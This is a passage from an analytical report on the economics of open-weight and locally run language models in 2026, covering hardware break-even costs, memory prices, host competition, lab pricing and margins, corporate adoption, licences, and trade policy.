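The paper also seems to underestimate how many tokens the chip can produce. Producing 288 million tokens a month at 70% use takes only about 157 tokens a second, and the chip produced twice that with five users. At the speeds measured with 200 users, it could produce roughly 8 billion tokens a month. That is more than the 3.7 billion needed to break even at 60 cents per million, but less than the 14.9 billion needed at 15 cents. By these measurements, a rented chip could pay off against the 60-cent tokens if a company had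 enough requests to keep it busy.

Wani and colleagues include maintenance in the cost of their server, but the other three teams leave out the time spent setting up and maintaining the machine. At $50 an hour, two hours of work a year would cost $100, more than the $83 a year that Knoop and Holtmann's card saves at 1 million tokens a day. At 30 million tokens a day, the card saves about $2,500 a year, enough to pay for an hour of maintenance a month.

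Some of the researchers have a commercial interest in the answer. Lenovo sells servers, and its researchers assume the server never stops, which favours owning one, though they state the assumption clearly enough for readers to change it. One of Olympio's co-authors works for Microsoft, which rents out servers, but that team's result counts against renting.

Although their headlines differ, the studies broadly agree that owning hardware saves money when the owner keeps it busy, or when it runs a small model good enough to replace expensive tokens. A single user with a laptop seldom keeps it busy enough, and saves on tokens only if they would otherwise keep buying expensive ones instead of switching to a cheaper model online.

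### The memory shortage

Hardware is getting more expensive while tokens get cheaper. Running a good model locally takes a lot of memory, and AI data centres have made memory scarce. The market researcher IDC estimates that AI customers have secured about half of memory production capacity, according to TechSpot's *PC shipments are headed for their lowest level since 2005* (2026). In the second quarter of 2026, average prices rose by 47% for DRAM, the working memory that holds a model, and by 63% for the flash memory in SSDs. In an August update, IDC (2026) put the rise in memory costs over the previous year at more than 300%.

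Computer makers are passing these costs on. 凤凰网's *等等党死心了！内存危机引爆PC大涨价* (2026), a Chinese report on IDC's December forecast, puts the increase in the average PC price at about 20% over the first three quarters of 2026. IDC expects the fourth-quarter average to be 34.8% higher than a year earlier, and prices to rise another 15.7% in 2027.

These averages may overstate the increase for any one machine, because makers are dropping cheap machines, which raises the average even if no machine's price changes. But prices of laptops with enough memory to run a good model could rise by more than the average. In an early forecast, IDC warned that the shortage might hurt "AI PCs" most because they tend to have more memory, according to Thurrott's *IDC Says Global Memory Shortage Could Tank PC and Smartphone Sales*.

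IDC has repeatedly underestimated the memory shortage. In the forecast Thurrott describes, it expected PC shipments to fall 4.9% in 2026 and average prices to rise 4 to 8%. In February, IDC (2026) expected shipments to fall 11.3%, followed by a flat market in 2027. By December, it expected falls of 13.9% in 2026 and 11.2% in 2027, to 227 million machines. Memory makers plan to add capacity in 2028, with some relief in the second half of the year, but much of the new supply will probably go to AI and server customers first.

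Smartphones, which can run only the smallest models, are also getting more expensive. IDC expects the average phone to cost $682 in 2027, up 16.5% (Gangwar, 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*).

Higher hardware prices and lower token prices both lengthen the break-even time, and their effects multiply. If an upgrade costs 34.8% more and the tokens it replaces cost half as much, it takes about 2.7 times as long to pay for itself. Data centres pay more for memory too, but they spread the cost over many more tokens.

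The shortage doesn't change the break-even calculation for people who already own a suitable laptop. Used laptops should also hold their value better while new ones are expensive, and the break-even formula leaves out resale value.

### Reasons other than price

Gillin reports that companies turn to open-weight models for lower costs, more choice and more flexibility. A hosted open model offers all three, so the case for running a model locally depends more on privacy, offline work and freedom from usage limits.

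Privacy matters most to organizations that handle other people's confidential information. Knoop and Holtmann point out that sending data to an outside AI provider can create problems under the European Union's data protection law and American health-records rules. Renting a private server improves privacy, but they consider its guarantees limited. A model running on a doctor's or lawyer's own laptop sends no data out, but the owner still has to protect the laptop.

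For the person with 30 questions a day, the protection of keeping everything on the laptop costs about $370 a year. A $2,000 upgrade that lasts five years costs $400 a year. Electricity would add $5, but they would save the $32 they would have spent on Luna. An extra $370 a year is a lot for someone who asks for recipes, but very little for a law firm that couldn't use an online model for its clients' files at all.

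A local model also works without an internet connection, for example on a ship or at a site whose owner bans outside connections. It keeps working when a provider has an outage or retires a model. Olympio and colleagues add that running a model locally lets users control how quickly it responds and adapt it to their own needs, which matters mostly to companies.

Local models have no usage limits apart from the speed of the machine. Heavy users who reach their subscription limits may value this more than the tokens' list price suggests, because they can run a model all night without tracking usage. The example laptop could generate about 2.6 million tokens in 24 hours, enough for many summaries and small programs, though a coding agent that keeps failing can run all night without producing anything useful.

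A small office can share one machine and get some of a data centre's advantage while keeping its data in the building. Knoop and Holtmann ran Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning switched off, on an RTX 5060 Ti, a gaming card with a list price of $500. It served 16 simultaneous requests at about 23 tokens a second each, and the first word typically appeared in under half a second. Longer prompts slowed the card sharply, so this setup suits an internal chatbot better than an agent that reads long documents.

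## What open models do to prices and margins

Hosted open models put more pressure on the labs' prices than laptop models do, because a data centre can sell an open model's tokens for less than most laptop owners spend producing them. This pressure mainly affects prices below the frontier. Tasks that an open model can do as well as a lab's model became much cheaper in 2026, while the labs' newest models cost more than their best models did in the spring.

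### Why hosts drive the price down

Suppose a host spends 20 cents generating a million tokens with an open model and sells them for $2. A second host can download the same weights and charge $1.50, and a third can charge $1. Customers lose little by switching, because every host runs the same model. Since no host has to recover the cost of training, the price drifts down until it barely covers chips, power and staff.

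Hosting companies cannot undercut the developer of a closed model as they can with an open one. On 18 November, GPT-6.2 Astra cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens whether the customer bought it from OpenAI, Amazon or Microsoft, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed*. Amazon and Microsoft sell it under licence and have no other source of the weights.

Competition between hosts takes time to reduce mark-ups, which may be why Wani and colleagues found much larger ones on a new Qwen model than on an older one. A licence can also keep hosts out. Kimi K3, whose licence requires larger hosts to negotiate with Moonshot, cost $15 per million output tokens in July, while GLM-5.2, which anyone may host freely, cost $4.40. Kimi K3 is also the stronger model, so the licence explains at most part of the difference.

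An open model's price can also start below its serving cost and then rise. In a November report on Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China wrote that leading Chinese developers are making heavy losses, sustained partly by state funds and subsidized computing. On 16 August, DeepSeek raised its output prices to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level, the first list-price rise for an open model in Mozilla's records. If DeepSeek had been selling below cost, no other host could have undercut it, and it could not have afforded to keep the limit its models put on the labs' prices that low.

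### Open and closed list prices overlap

The table compares the prices of leading closed, cheaper closed and open models. The closed prices are from the autumn, but the open ones are older. The Gemma price is from May, and Fortune (2026) collected the Kimi and GLM prices in July. The DeepSeek range comes from applying the August rise to its July price of 87 cents.

| Model | Type | Price per million output tokens |
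|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Closed | $40.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Closed | $40.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | $20.00 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | $15.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Closed | $10.00 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | $4.40 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Open | $2.00–4.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Closed | $0.50 |
| Gemma 4 26B, hosted | Open | $0.30 |

Open models are not always cheaper. GPT-6.2 Sol costs a third less than Kimi K3 did in July, and Luna costs about a ninth as much as GLM-5.2, though GLM-5.2 is a much larger model.

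The price of OpenAI's best model has risen over the year. GPT-5.5 cost $30 per million output tokens in the spring, double the price of GPT-5.4, according to Kilo's *You Don't Have to Use Fable and Mythos* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's leading model in July, also cost $30. GPT-6 Astra arrived in September at $50, according to OpenAI's price list, and the price fell to $40 in November with GPT-6.2 Astra.

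Meanwhile, the price of a given level of ability fell quickly. GPT-6 Sol came out in September at $10 and beat GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's best model in July, on benchmarks. Customers could get the same ability for a third of the price two months later. Prices in 2026 therefore fit both the price-cap view and the catch-up view.

### The price of a finished task

Thompson's point that cheap tokens may not give cheap answers applies to failed attempts too, so a better measure than the token price is

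cost per finished task = tokens per attempt × price per token ÷ chance of success

GLM-5.2's output is nearly seven times cheaper than GPT-5.5's per token but only 2.5 times cheaper per task, because GLM-5.2 uses more tokens. Willison quotes Artificial Analysis's finding that it wrote 43,000 output tokens per task on the Intelligence Index, up from 26,000 for GLM-5.1. GPT-5.5 wrote about 16,000, according to Morph, a vendor of tools for coding agents. GLM-5.2's output therefore costs 19 cents per task at $4.40 per million tokens, and GPT-5.5's costs 48 cents at $30 per million. Morph puts GLM-5.2's full cost at about 46 cents per task, so input must make up more than half of that. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, which also uses Artificial Analysis's data, is more favourable to GLM-5.2 and puts its cost at as little as a quarter of GPT-5.5's.

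Failures narrow the gap further. Suppose GPT-5.5 finishes 80% of tasks and GLM-5.2 finishes 60%. The output then costs 60 cents per finished task with GPT-5.5 and 32 cents with GLM-5.2. If an employee who costs $60 an hour spends a minute noticing each failure, the totals become 85 cents and 98 cents, so GLM-5.2 is more expensive despite its cheaper tokens. Companies avoid this labor cost when they can check results automatically, so open models save the most on those tasks.

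Closed models with identical prices can differ even more. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra both cost $8 and $40, but OpenAI reported that Astra scored 5.5 points higher on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at 5% of the cost. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) notes that Fable's results exclude nine tasks on which a weaker fallback model replaced it. OpenAI chose the test, and the gap is probably smaller on others, but a buyer who compared only list prices would see no difference between the two models.

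For agents, the price of cached input matters as much as the price of output. The coding task in the earlier example uses 3 million tokens, 99% of them input. With all the input cached, it would cost $4.47 on GPT-6 Astra and $2.39 on GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI cut the list price by 20% but the price of cached input by 60%, so the task became 47% cheaper.

Mixing models can save more than replacing one with another. Cursor, a coding platform, put the cost of building a web browser from scratch at a little over $10,000 using only GPT-5.5. Splitting the work between Cursor's own Composer model and Claude Opus 4.8 cost $1,339, according to *maxxing puts OpenAI and Anthropic IPOs at risk* (2026). Cursor sells Composer, so it has a reason to publicize this comparison. A fairer comparison would also have included Opus 4.8 working alone.

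### Which companies have moved work to open models

The best-documented examples come from the House investigation, because the committees had company documents, written answers and briefings. Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen on American servers. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), one powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarizes about 250,000 support cases and calls a day.

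The labs lose little revenue when such work moves to open models, even with this many requests. If each of Airbnb's 330,000 daily requests had 3,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens, a lab would earn about $66,000 a year from them at Luna's prices, $1.3 million at GPT-6.2 Sol's and $5.3 million at Astra's. Anthropic alone took in about $17 billion in the third quarter.

DoorDash told the committees that it had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It said that replacing one of them, which is embedded in a larger system, could take up to six months, but that it could move most of the other work almost immediately. A lab that offered a better deal could therefore win much of this work back, but DoorDash could leave that lab just as easily.

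Airbnb and DoorDash have not paid any Chinese developer, so their use of these models does not appear in any developer's revenue. Comparisons of revenue therefore understate how much open models are used.

The third company, Cursor's maker Anysphere, built its flagship Composer 2 model on a base model from Moonshot AI. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Other products may contain open models that nobody has identified. The committees called the three companies illustrative, and these cases can't show how common the practice is. The two chairmen also want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work, which gives them a reason to stress how far the models have spread.

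DoorDash's co-founder Andy Fang said that the company gives "lower-level work" to Kimi and harder tasks to Fable. Startmag, citing the Financial Times, adds that he considered the combination better and cheaper than Anthropic's models alone. Brian Armstrong of the crypto exchange Coinbase wrote in June that the company had halved its AI spending by moving more employees to Kimi and GLM models. Fortune (2026), also citing the Financial Times, reported that the startup Lindy had dropped Anthropic for DeepSeek.

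The gross margin of Harvey, a legal AI company, fell from about 50% at the start of 2026 to minus 50% in June as customers used its agents far more, according to *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights* (Constantin, 2026). For every $100 that customers paid, Harvey was spending about $150 to serve them, mainly on the models it rented. In August it released its own model, built on Kimi K3, and its margin turned positive again. This means its serving cost fell by at least a third relative to revenue, and much of that money had been going to the labs.

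These figures come from Bloomberg's unnamed sources, who said that other changes in how Harvey uses AI also helped. Anthropic told investors in a slide that Harvey still needs Opus for its hardest tasks. 金融界's *开源模型逼AI巨头打补贴战，OpenAI和Anthropic高估值承压* (July 2026) similarly reports that Harvey tried GLM-5.2 first and called Fable 5 when a task proved too hard. It also reports that about half the customers of Hex, a data analysis company, had connected Kimi to their work within two weeks. Both claims come from a monitoring service, 动察Beating, rather than from the companies, so they deserve less weight than the House findings.

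### What token counts add

*Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports that more than half of all tokens on Vercel's gateway went to open models in August, and that the average price per token fell by 23.2%. This average can fall even if no seller changes a price, because customers can move to cheaper models. For example, if closed tokens cost $5 per million, open tokens cost 50 cents per million, and the open share rises from 45% to 56%, the average price falls by 17%.

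Fireworks, a company that hosts open models, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day in August. Cloutier and colleagues say that this was twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. OpenAI's volume had probably grown by August, so the comparison probably overstates Fireworks' lead, but hosted open models are clearly no longer a niche for developers.

Large companies have moved more slowly. Kulp (2026) reports in *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* that open models were still "far from the norm" in big businesses in late August. PwC's chief AI engineer said clients were constantly asking about them, but he didn't see anyone using them at scale. This is consistent with the evidence of faster switching if most of the early switching came from startups and software developers, who choose their own models and use many tokens.

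### Why buyers still pay the labs

Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from about $4.7 billion at the start of 2026 to nearly $17 billion in the third quarter, while open models trailed closed ones by only a few months. In Interconnects' *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*, Lambert attributed this growth largely to Anthropic having the best coding model, and the only one that could do the work. He also called GLM-5.2 the first of many credible open alternatives. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew by $6.9 billion in the second quarter and by $5.2 billion in the third, after GLM-5.2 came out in June, according to figures it gave investors, reported by Patience. Competition from open models may have contributed to the slowdown, but Anthropic was also short of computing power, which would have slowed its growth anyway.

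Lambert argues that professionals will pay for the best tool, and this holds even for a single job. With all its input cached, the coding task in the earlier example costs $1.79 on Fable 5.2, about what a programmer on $100 an hour earns in a minute. Fable pays for itself if it saves the programmer two minutes of correction. Slightly better support summaries at Airbnb would not save time, because no employee reads each one closely enough to benefit. This is consistent with Lambert's expectation, in Interconnects, that open models will spread fastest in repetitive automation.

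Running an open model also takes work. In Mozilla's survey, open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. The obstacles developers named most often were infrastructure costs (27%), security and compliance (26%), maintenance (24%) and the difficulty of deployment (23%). Only 17% said the models weren't good enough. Paying a host to run the model removes some of these problems, so better hosting could win customers for open models even if the models themselves don't improve.

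Closed models are still clearly better in some areas. Mozilla cites a test that requires finding several facts scattered through a million tokens of text. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41%. That difference matters to a law firm searching a large case file. Closed providers also include security certification and health-records compliance in their standard package.

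American companies that refuse to use Chinese models have fewer open models to choose from. The best American open model placed tenth in the ranking that the House committees reviewed, behind six Chinese ones. Because these buyers' best open alternative is weaker, frontier labs can charge them more before they switch. Public list prices make it hard to charge them more than other customers, but large customers negotiate their own discounts.

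Customers sometimes have reason to trust open models more than the labs' own. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from supplying Fable 5 to foreign nationals, which forced the company to disable the model worldwide, according to Tom's Hardware. Zhipu began rolling out GLM-5.2 the next day. Anthropic later restored Fable 5, but its customers had learned that a government order could switch off a model their business depended on, which can't happen to weights they have already downloaded.

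Customers also worry that a lab will compete with them. Fitz Nowlan, an executive at the software company SmartBear, gave this as one reason to consider open models. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French lab Mistral, which sells an alternative, points to Anthropic cutting off the coding tool Windsurf while building Claude Code. In September, OpenAI moved to end its contract with Cursor after SpaceX bought Cursor, saying Elon Musk's businesses had previously breached OpenAI's terms.

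### How the labs have responded

The labs have cut prices most sharply on their cheaper models, such as GPT-6 Luna and Sol. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 is cheaper to run than Fable 5 and better at many tasks, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. In *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for its most expensive model, Anthropic now recommends starting with Opus 5.5 for most everyday coding and office work.

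Anthropic and OpenAI seem to watch each other when pricing their top models. In September, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Anthropic then priced Fable 5.2 at $8 and $40, and on 17 November OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same prices. The open model Kimi K3 had cost far less than both labs' models since July, so it doesn't explain why their prices moved together.

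List prices understate how much labs are giving up to keep customers, because some discounts come as free usage. One supplier gave Pylon, a customer support platform, about $1.6 million of free tokens this year, and Pylon also got several months of unlimited use, according to 金融界, which doesn't name the supplier. Free tokens lower a lab's gross margin because the lab pays to serve them and earns nothing from them.

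Labs are also changing how they bill, because flat subscriptions lose money on the heaviest users. Constantin reports that OpenAI and Anthropic now charge business customers for use on top of the subscription fee. OpenAI's business price list shows token rates for the models inside ChatGPT. Charging for use protects the labs' margins but also shows customers what each task costs. Harvey faced these charges just as its token use was rising twentyfold.

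The labs' own agents, such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, give customers something besides tokens to pay for and add to the switching costs that PitchBook described. But OpenAI is closing the service that let customers fine-tune its models on their own data, and new customers can no longer use it. Open models have gained some of their best-known customers through this kind of work, including Airbnb, which customized Qwen, and Harvey, which trained Kimi K3 further.

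In August 2025 OpenAI also released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. They gave customers who wanted to run their own model an American option, though OpenAI earns nothing when somebody else hosts them. They were much less capable than OpenAI's best closed models, so they put little of its most profitable business at risk. By 2026, Chinese developers' models had overtaken them.

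### How much of the fall in prices comes from open models

Prices for a given level of ability were falling long before open models were good. Mozilla estimates that the price of the cheapest model of GPT-4's quality fell about 60-fold over 45 months, or by half roughly every seven and a half months. More than half of that period came before DeepSeek released R1.

Franzen reports that OpenAI attributes the September price cuts to better inference and caching. Falling costs let a lab cut prices, but a lab with no rivals would usually keep part of the saving. GPT-6 Sol's price fell by two thirds, so either its costs fell about as much and OpenAI passed on nearly all the saving, or OpenAI accepted a lower margin. Either explanation suggests strong competition, from Anthropic and Google as well as from open models.

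The case that open models hold down prices is strongest for cheap, routine work. OpenAI's Luna costs only a little more than small hosted open models, and OpenAI would risk losing many customers if it charged several dollars for the same quality. The case is weakest for frontier models, where the labs' prices are more than twice Kimi K3's and match each other to the dollar.

### What is known about gross margins

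Anthropic's published accounts don't include a gross margin, but they're enough to estimate a rough lower limit. If all of the $9.9 billion that Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter had gone to serving customers, its gross margin would have been 42%. Some of that money went to other things, so the true margin was probably higher. It could be lower, though, if Anthropic recorded some serving costs elsewhere, such as the commissions that cloud companies take for selling Claude.

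Patience reports that Anthropic told investors its adjusted operating margin was 11% for the same quarter, though the published accounts showed a small operating loss. Neither figure shows how the margin on each token changes, because both also depend on research spending.

Price cuts alone aren't good evidence about margins either. Suppose OpenAI spent $12 producing a million output tokens of GPT-5.6 Sol and sold them for $30, a gross margin of 60%. At GPT-6 Sol's price of $10, it would lose $2 per million tokens if its costs hadn't changed. If its costs fell to $4, the margin would still be 60%, but the profit per million tokens would be $6 instead of $18. OpenAI would need to sell three times as many tokens to earn the same amount to put towards its next model.

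Large customers have the most to gain from building their own models on open weights, because they can spread the cost of training over more tokens. Two customers accounted for about a fifth of Anthropic's first-half revenue of $16.3 billion, according to the Wall Street Journal figures that Patience cites. If the two were equal in size and one had moved half its work to an open model, Anthropic would have lost about $800 million in revenue over the six months. Either customer could also use the option of leaving to negotiate a lower price, which would reduce Anthropic's margin without adding to any count of open-model tokens.

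## Whether companies will keep releasing strong open models

A customer can threaten to leave a lab for an open model only while someone keeps paying to train good ones. Companies were still releasing strong open models in early December 2026. But some were keeping their best model closed, selling a model for weeks before releasing its weights, or asking for a share of what other companies earn from it.

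No developer can recall weights that people have already downloaded. If all releases stopped tomorrow, Kimi K3.1 Pro would still limit what labs can charge for the work it does well. But the labs would keep improving their own models, so each month the limit would apply to less of what they sell.

### What a company gains by giving a model away

Competition between hosts pushes the price of an open model down towards the cost of running it, so the developer can't count on token sales to pay for training and has to benefit in some other way. One way, which Lambert lists in his Harvard lecture, is to make the products customers use with your own as cheap as possible. For example, a company that rents out chips benefits when the models that run on them are free.

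Suppose a cloud company spends $500 million training a model and keeps 30 cents of every extra dollar of cloud sales. The model has to bring in about $1.7 billion of extra sales to pay for itself. But customers can also run the weights on competitors' clouds, and if half of the new sales go there, the model has to create about $3.3 billion of sales across the industry. A licence that collects a share of the competitors' revenue would recover some of the money that goes to them.

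Amazon released Ergo, a model with about a trillion parameters, under a licence of this kind on 1 December. This surprised observers because Amazon had shut its advanced AI lab in July. Lambert (2026) says in *Podcast #21* that Amazon and Nvidia both want models to become a cheap commodity, and that Amazon has its own chips to sell. He adds that Amazon's chief executive told investors that customers wanted a good open model they could control and were worried about depending on China.

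Meta's reasons are harder to see. In October it released Muse Wonder, a closed model that competes with the best from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Three days later it published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which runs on two Mac Studio desktop computers. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) lists 816 billion total parameters and 42 billion active ones. Patience points out that Meta earns nothing directly from either model, has no cloud business to sell them through, and may lose buyers of the closed model to its own free one. Weakening rivals is a plausible motive, since Meta makes its money from advertising and a fall in the price of AI hurts it much less than it hurts OpenAI or Anthropic.

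Moonshot AI, Zhipu and DeepSeek have no large cloud or advertising business to support them. According to Interconnects, they originally chose to release open models because they needed adoption, attention and feedback, especially from developers around San Francisco. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, says these companies know few people would pay for a Chinese model that trails frontier models.

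A shortage of computing power also favours release. Three days after announcing Kimi K3 in July, Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions because it couldn't meet demand, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Once it released the weights, other companies could serve the customers it had turned away. K3's licence requires the larger hosts to negotiate with Moonshot, so Moonshot can also earn money from them.

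For now, investors pay for much of the training. After K3's success, Moonshot told investors it planned to list its shares in Hong Kong within six months, according to a Bloomberg report cited in thezvi's newsletter post *On Kimi K3*. A strong free model is good advertising for a share sale. Openness may also help with recruitment, though the evidence is slight. Lambert says he started building open models partly because it was an unusual career path for somebody outside the big labs.

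These companies also need less money than the American labs. Interconnects reports that they have raised orders of magnitude less capital, and suggests one reason is that catching up costs less than inventing the next method. Moonshot says K3's design and training are about 2.5 times as efficient as K2's, which implies about 40% of the computing for the same result. In Interconnects' mid-2026 predictions, Lambert nevertheless expected Chinese labs to run into funding trouble before American ones, and expected their models to show the effects three to nine months later. If the trouble started in December 2026, weaker releases would appear between March and September 2027.

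### What the Chinese government wants

In July, in the week of the K3 announcement, Xi Jinping committed China to open-source AI in a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. According to Interconnects, there is no known earlier public statement on the subject by a senior Chinese leader. Interconnects compares the policy with China's approach to cars and solar panels, where companies won wide adoption first and looked for profits later.

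Ball and thezvi both doubt that the Chinese government's support for open models is permanent. Ball thinks officials allow such strong releases mostly because they underestimate how powerful AI will become, and partly because of the shortage of computing power and China's habit of exporting aggressively. In thezvi's view, the government will support openness for as long as it can, then restrict it abruptly if a model looks too dangerous. Both are guesses by outsiders, as thezvi acknowledges.

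### Flagship models held back

Alibaba has changed course twice in a few months. It used to sell its largest models only through its cloud. In August it released the weights of the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8-Max, its first downloadable "Max" model. On 16 November it launched Qwen4-Max, which is the same size, but kept the weights closed. Its announcement promised open releases only for smaller Qwen4 models, according to *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), a post on the Korean developers' forum PyTorchKR.

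In July, thezvi suggested that Alibaba had opened its flagship because its closed models weren't good enough to compete with American ones. If that is right, its later decision to release Qwen4-Max without open weights may mean that it now thinks it can compete. The evidence for this is mixed. Qwen4-Max came first on 4 of the 16 tests in Alibaba's own announcement. It scored 48.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, compared with 67.2 for Kimi K3.1 (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*).

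Qwen4-Max is closed but still inexpensive. Alibaba charges $4.50 per million output tokens, about a ninth of the price of GPT-6.2 Astra and less than half that of GPT-6.2 Sol. A cheap closed model can therefore hold down the American labs' prices too, but less effectively than an open model, because Alibaba is the only seller and can raise the price whenever it likes. Companies such as Airbnb, which runs older Qwen models on American servers, also can't run Qwen4-Max that way.

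Other developers delay releasing the weights instead of withholding them. Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July and promised the weights by 27 July. K3.1 Pro also went on sale some weeks before its weights came out. During the delay, Moonshot faces no competition from other hosts of the same model. Its two models came out about three months apart, so a one-month delay would cover about a third of the time a model is its newest.

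Safety may become another reason to hold models back. A headline alongside TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (4 December 2026) reported that DeepSeek had set safety conditions for releasing its most capable weights. DeepSeek has been among the most generous developers, with licences that allow nearly any use.

### Licences that ask for money

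Developers attach the most conditions to their largest models:

| Model | Total parameters | Main licence terms |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B (Google) | 26 billion | Apache 2.0, nearly any use |
| Qwen4-35B-A3B (Alibaba) | 35 billion | Apache 2.0, nearly any use |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | about 120 billion | Apache 2.0, nearly any use |
| GLM-5.2 (Zhipu) | 753 billion | MIT, nearly any use |
| Muse Spark Open (Meta) | 816 billion | Separate agreement for inference sellers above $20 million in revenue; limits on use |
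| Ergo (Amazon) | about 1 trillion | Share of revenue; limits on use |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 2.8 trillion | Separate agreement for inference sellers above $20 million in revenue |

Licence terms can change quickly. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence in June, then in August added a security review for very large companies to the licence for GLM-5.3. Google loosened the terms for its small models. The terms for the first three Gemma generations allowed it to restrict use remotely, but it released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0 instead.

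Revenue sharing can pay for training if the model becomes popular enough. Suppose a licence takes 10% of the hosts' revenue, and hosts charge an average of 50 cents per million tokens. The developer gets 5 cents per million, so recovering a training bill of $100 million takes 2,000 trillion tokens. Fireworks was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day in August across all its models, and at that rate it would take about 50 days to process that many. A model that became the standard choice at several large hosts could recover its training cost within months, but a less popular one might never do so. The developer also has to find out what each host earned and collect its share.

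Lambert wants to know whether the companies using these licences think they work, because that will show whether the new American releases are likely to last. Even if the licences work, they will do little to reduce the price pressure on frontier labs, since a host that spends 20 cents producing a million tokens and gives up 10% of its revenue can break even by charging about 22 cents.

### The argument that free models work like dumping

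In trade, dumping means selling goods abroad below cost, which can ruin local producers and leave the seller free to raise prices later. Ball's July post about Kimi K3 describes a similar danger without using the word.

In an essay that Willison (2026) quoted in June, Ball wrote that a new model earns good margins only in its first few months on sale, before competitors catch up. He argues that strong free models make it harder for a lab to recover its costs, so investors have less reason to pay for data centres. He thinks that if open models came to dominate, private companies would stop treating models as a product and the state would provide them as "digital public infrastructure", an outcome he calls "full AI communism". He also says that while he worked in government, people lobbied him for a federally funded data centre costing at least $10 billion, where startups could train models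 at a subsidy and then give them away.

The comparison with dumping is only partly right. The House committees found that leading Chinese developers were making heavy losses, which suggests prices below cost, but part of their price advantage comes from cheaper training. The second stage of dumping, raising prices once competitors are ruined, also works badly with open weights. A developer could not raise the price of a released model, because any host could go on selling it, so it could only close its next one. DeepSeek's price rise in August and Alibaba's decision in November look a little like that stage, but Anthropic and OpenAI were still in business and charging far more than either company.

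The usual reply is that free foundational technology moves investment elsewhere instead of destroying it. Bedor (2026), in *The Arguments Against Open Source AI are Very Bad*, points out that all commercial software, including the frontier labs' own, relies on open-source software. The businesses built on Linux, including cloud computing, are much larger than the one Linux took from Sun. Ball's critics expect open models to support new businesses in the same way.

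Linux was much cheaper to make, however. Artzi notes that engineers can choose to contribute their labour to open-source software, while somebody has to buy the large amounts of hardware and energy needed to train a model. Large companies do sometimes pay for free infrastructure, as Google does with Android, but thezvi, who raises that example, doubts that this would make financial sense at the current level of AI spending. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in a single quarter, and a company that gave away models of that quality would have to cover comparable spending from its other businesses.

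Sellers of chips and cloud services can probably afford to support models that trail the frontier by some months, since those cost less to train. They are much less likely to pay for models that advance the frontier. Ball's argument is therefore strong as a warning about investment in the very best models, but weaker as a forecast that free models will leave AI development to the state.

### Bans and export controls

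Ball, who is not calling for a ban, predicted in the July post that the Trump administration would discourage Chinese models by having agencies publish warnings about them. A bank or power company would then avoid the models, while startups could keep using them.

Officials had already considered stronger measures. Axios, quoted by Interconnects, reported that in 2025 the Commerce Department discussed putting Chinese labs on its Entity List, which would have cut off American access without a licence. The White House considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who wanted less regulation stopped these plans, but K3 revived the idea of a ban. In September, after the Nvidia-led campaign against restrictions that Masnick described, Mozilla reported that Washington had "debated a ban and declined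 it".

Later events were closer to Ball's prediction. In September, three agencies issued their advisory on distillation. In November, the Republican chairmen of two House committees recommended keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models instead. According to Ball, several federal departments had already stopped their staff from using Chinese AI. Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, disputed his account and said Congress had restricted only some uses of DeepSeek.

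A ban would let the labs charge American customers more, but the increase would be smaller now than in July because those customers could turn to Ergo, which scored 38 on the current Intelligence Index, compared with the low 40s for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Foreign customers could keep using Kimi. Lambert also thinks a ban on powerful open models would fail in practice, because training a model just behind the frontier costs little compared with serving one to millions of people. Another country would eventually train and release one, and Americans would get it with less oversight.

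The Chinese government is tightening its own export rules, though less for open models. On 16 October it proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, some of which involve models and agents, AsiaOne reported that month. The draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not selling access to them through an app or API. It exempts technology that is already public and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports. Even with simpler licensing, officials could delay or refuse a release, and they would be most likely to do so with the strongest models. A company could avoid licensing by keeping its model closed and selling access worldwide through an app or API.

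### Why small models may keep coming

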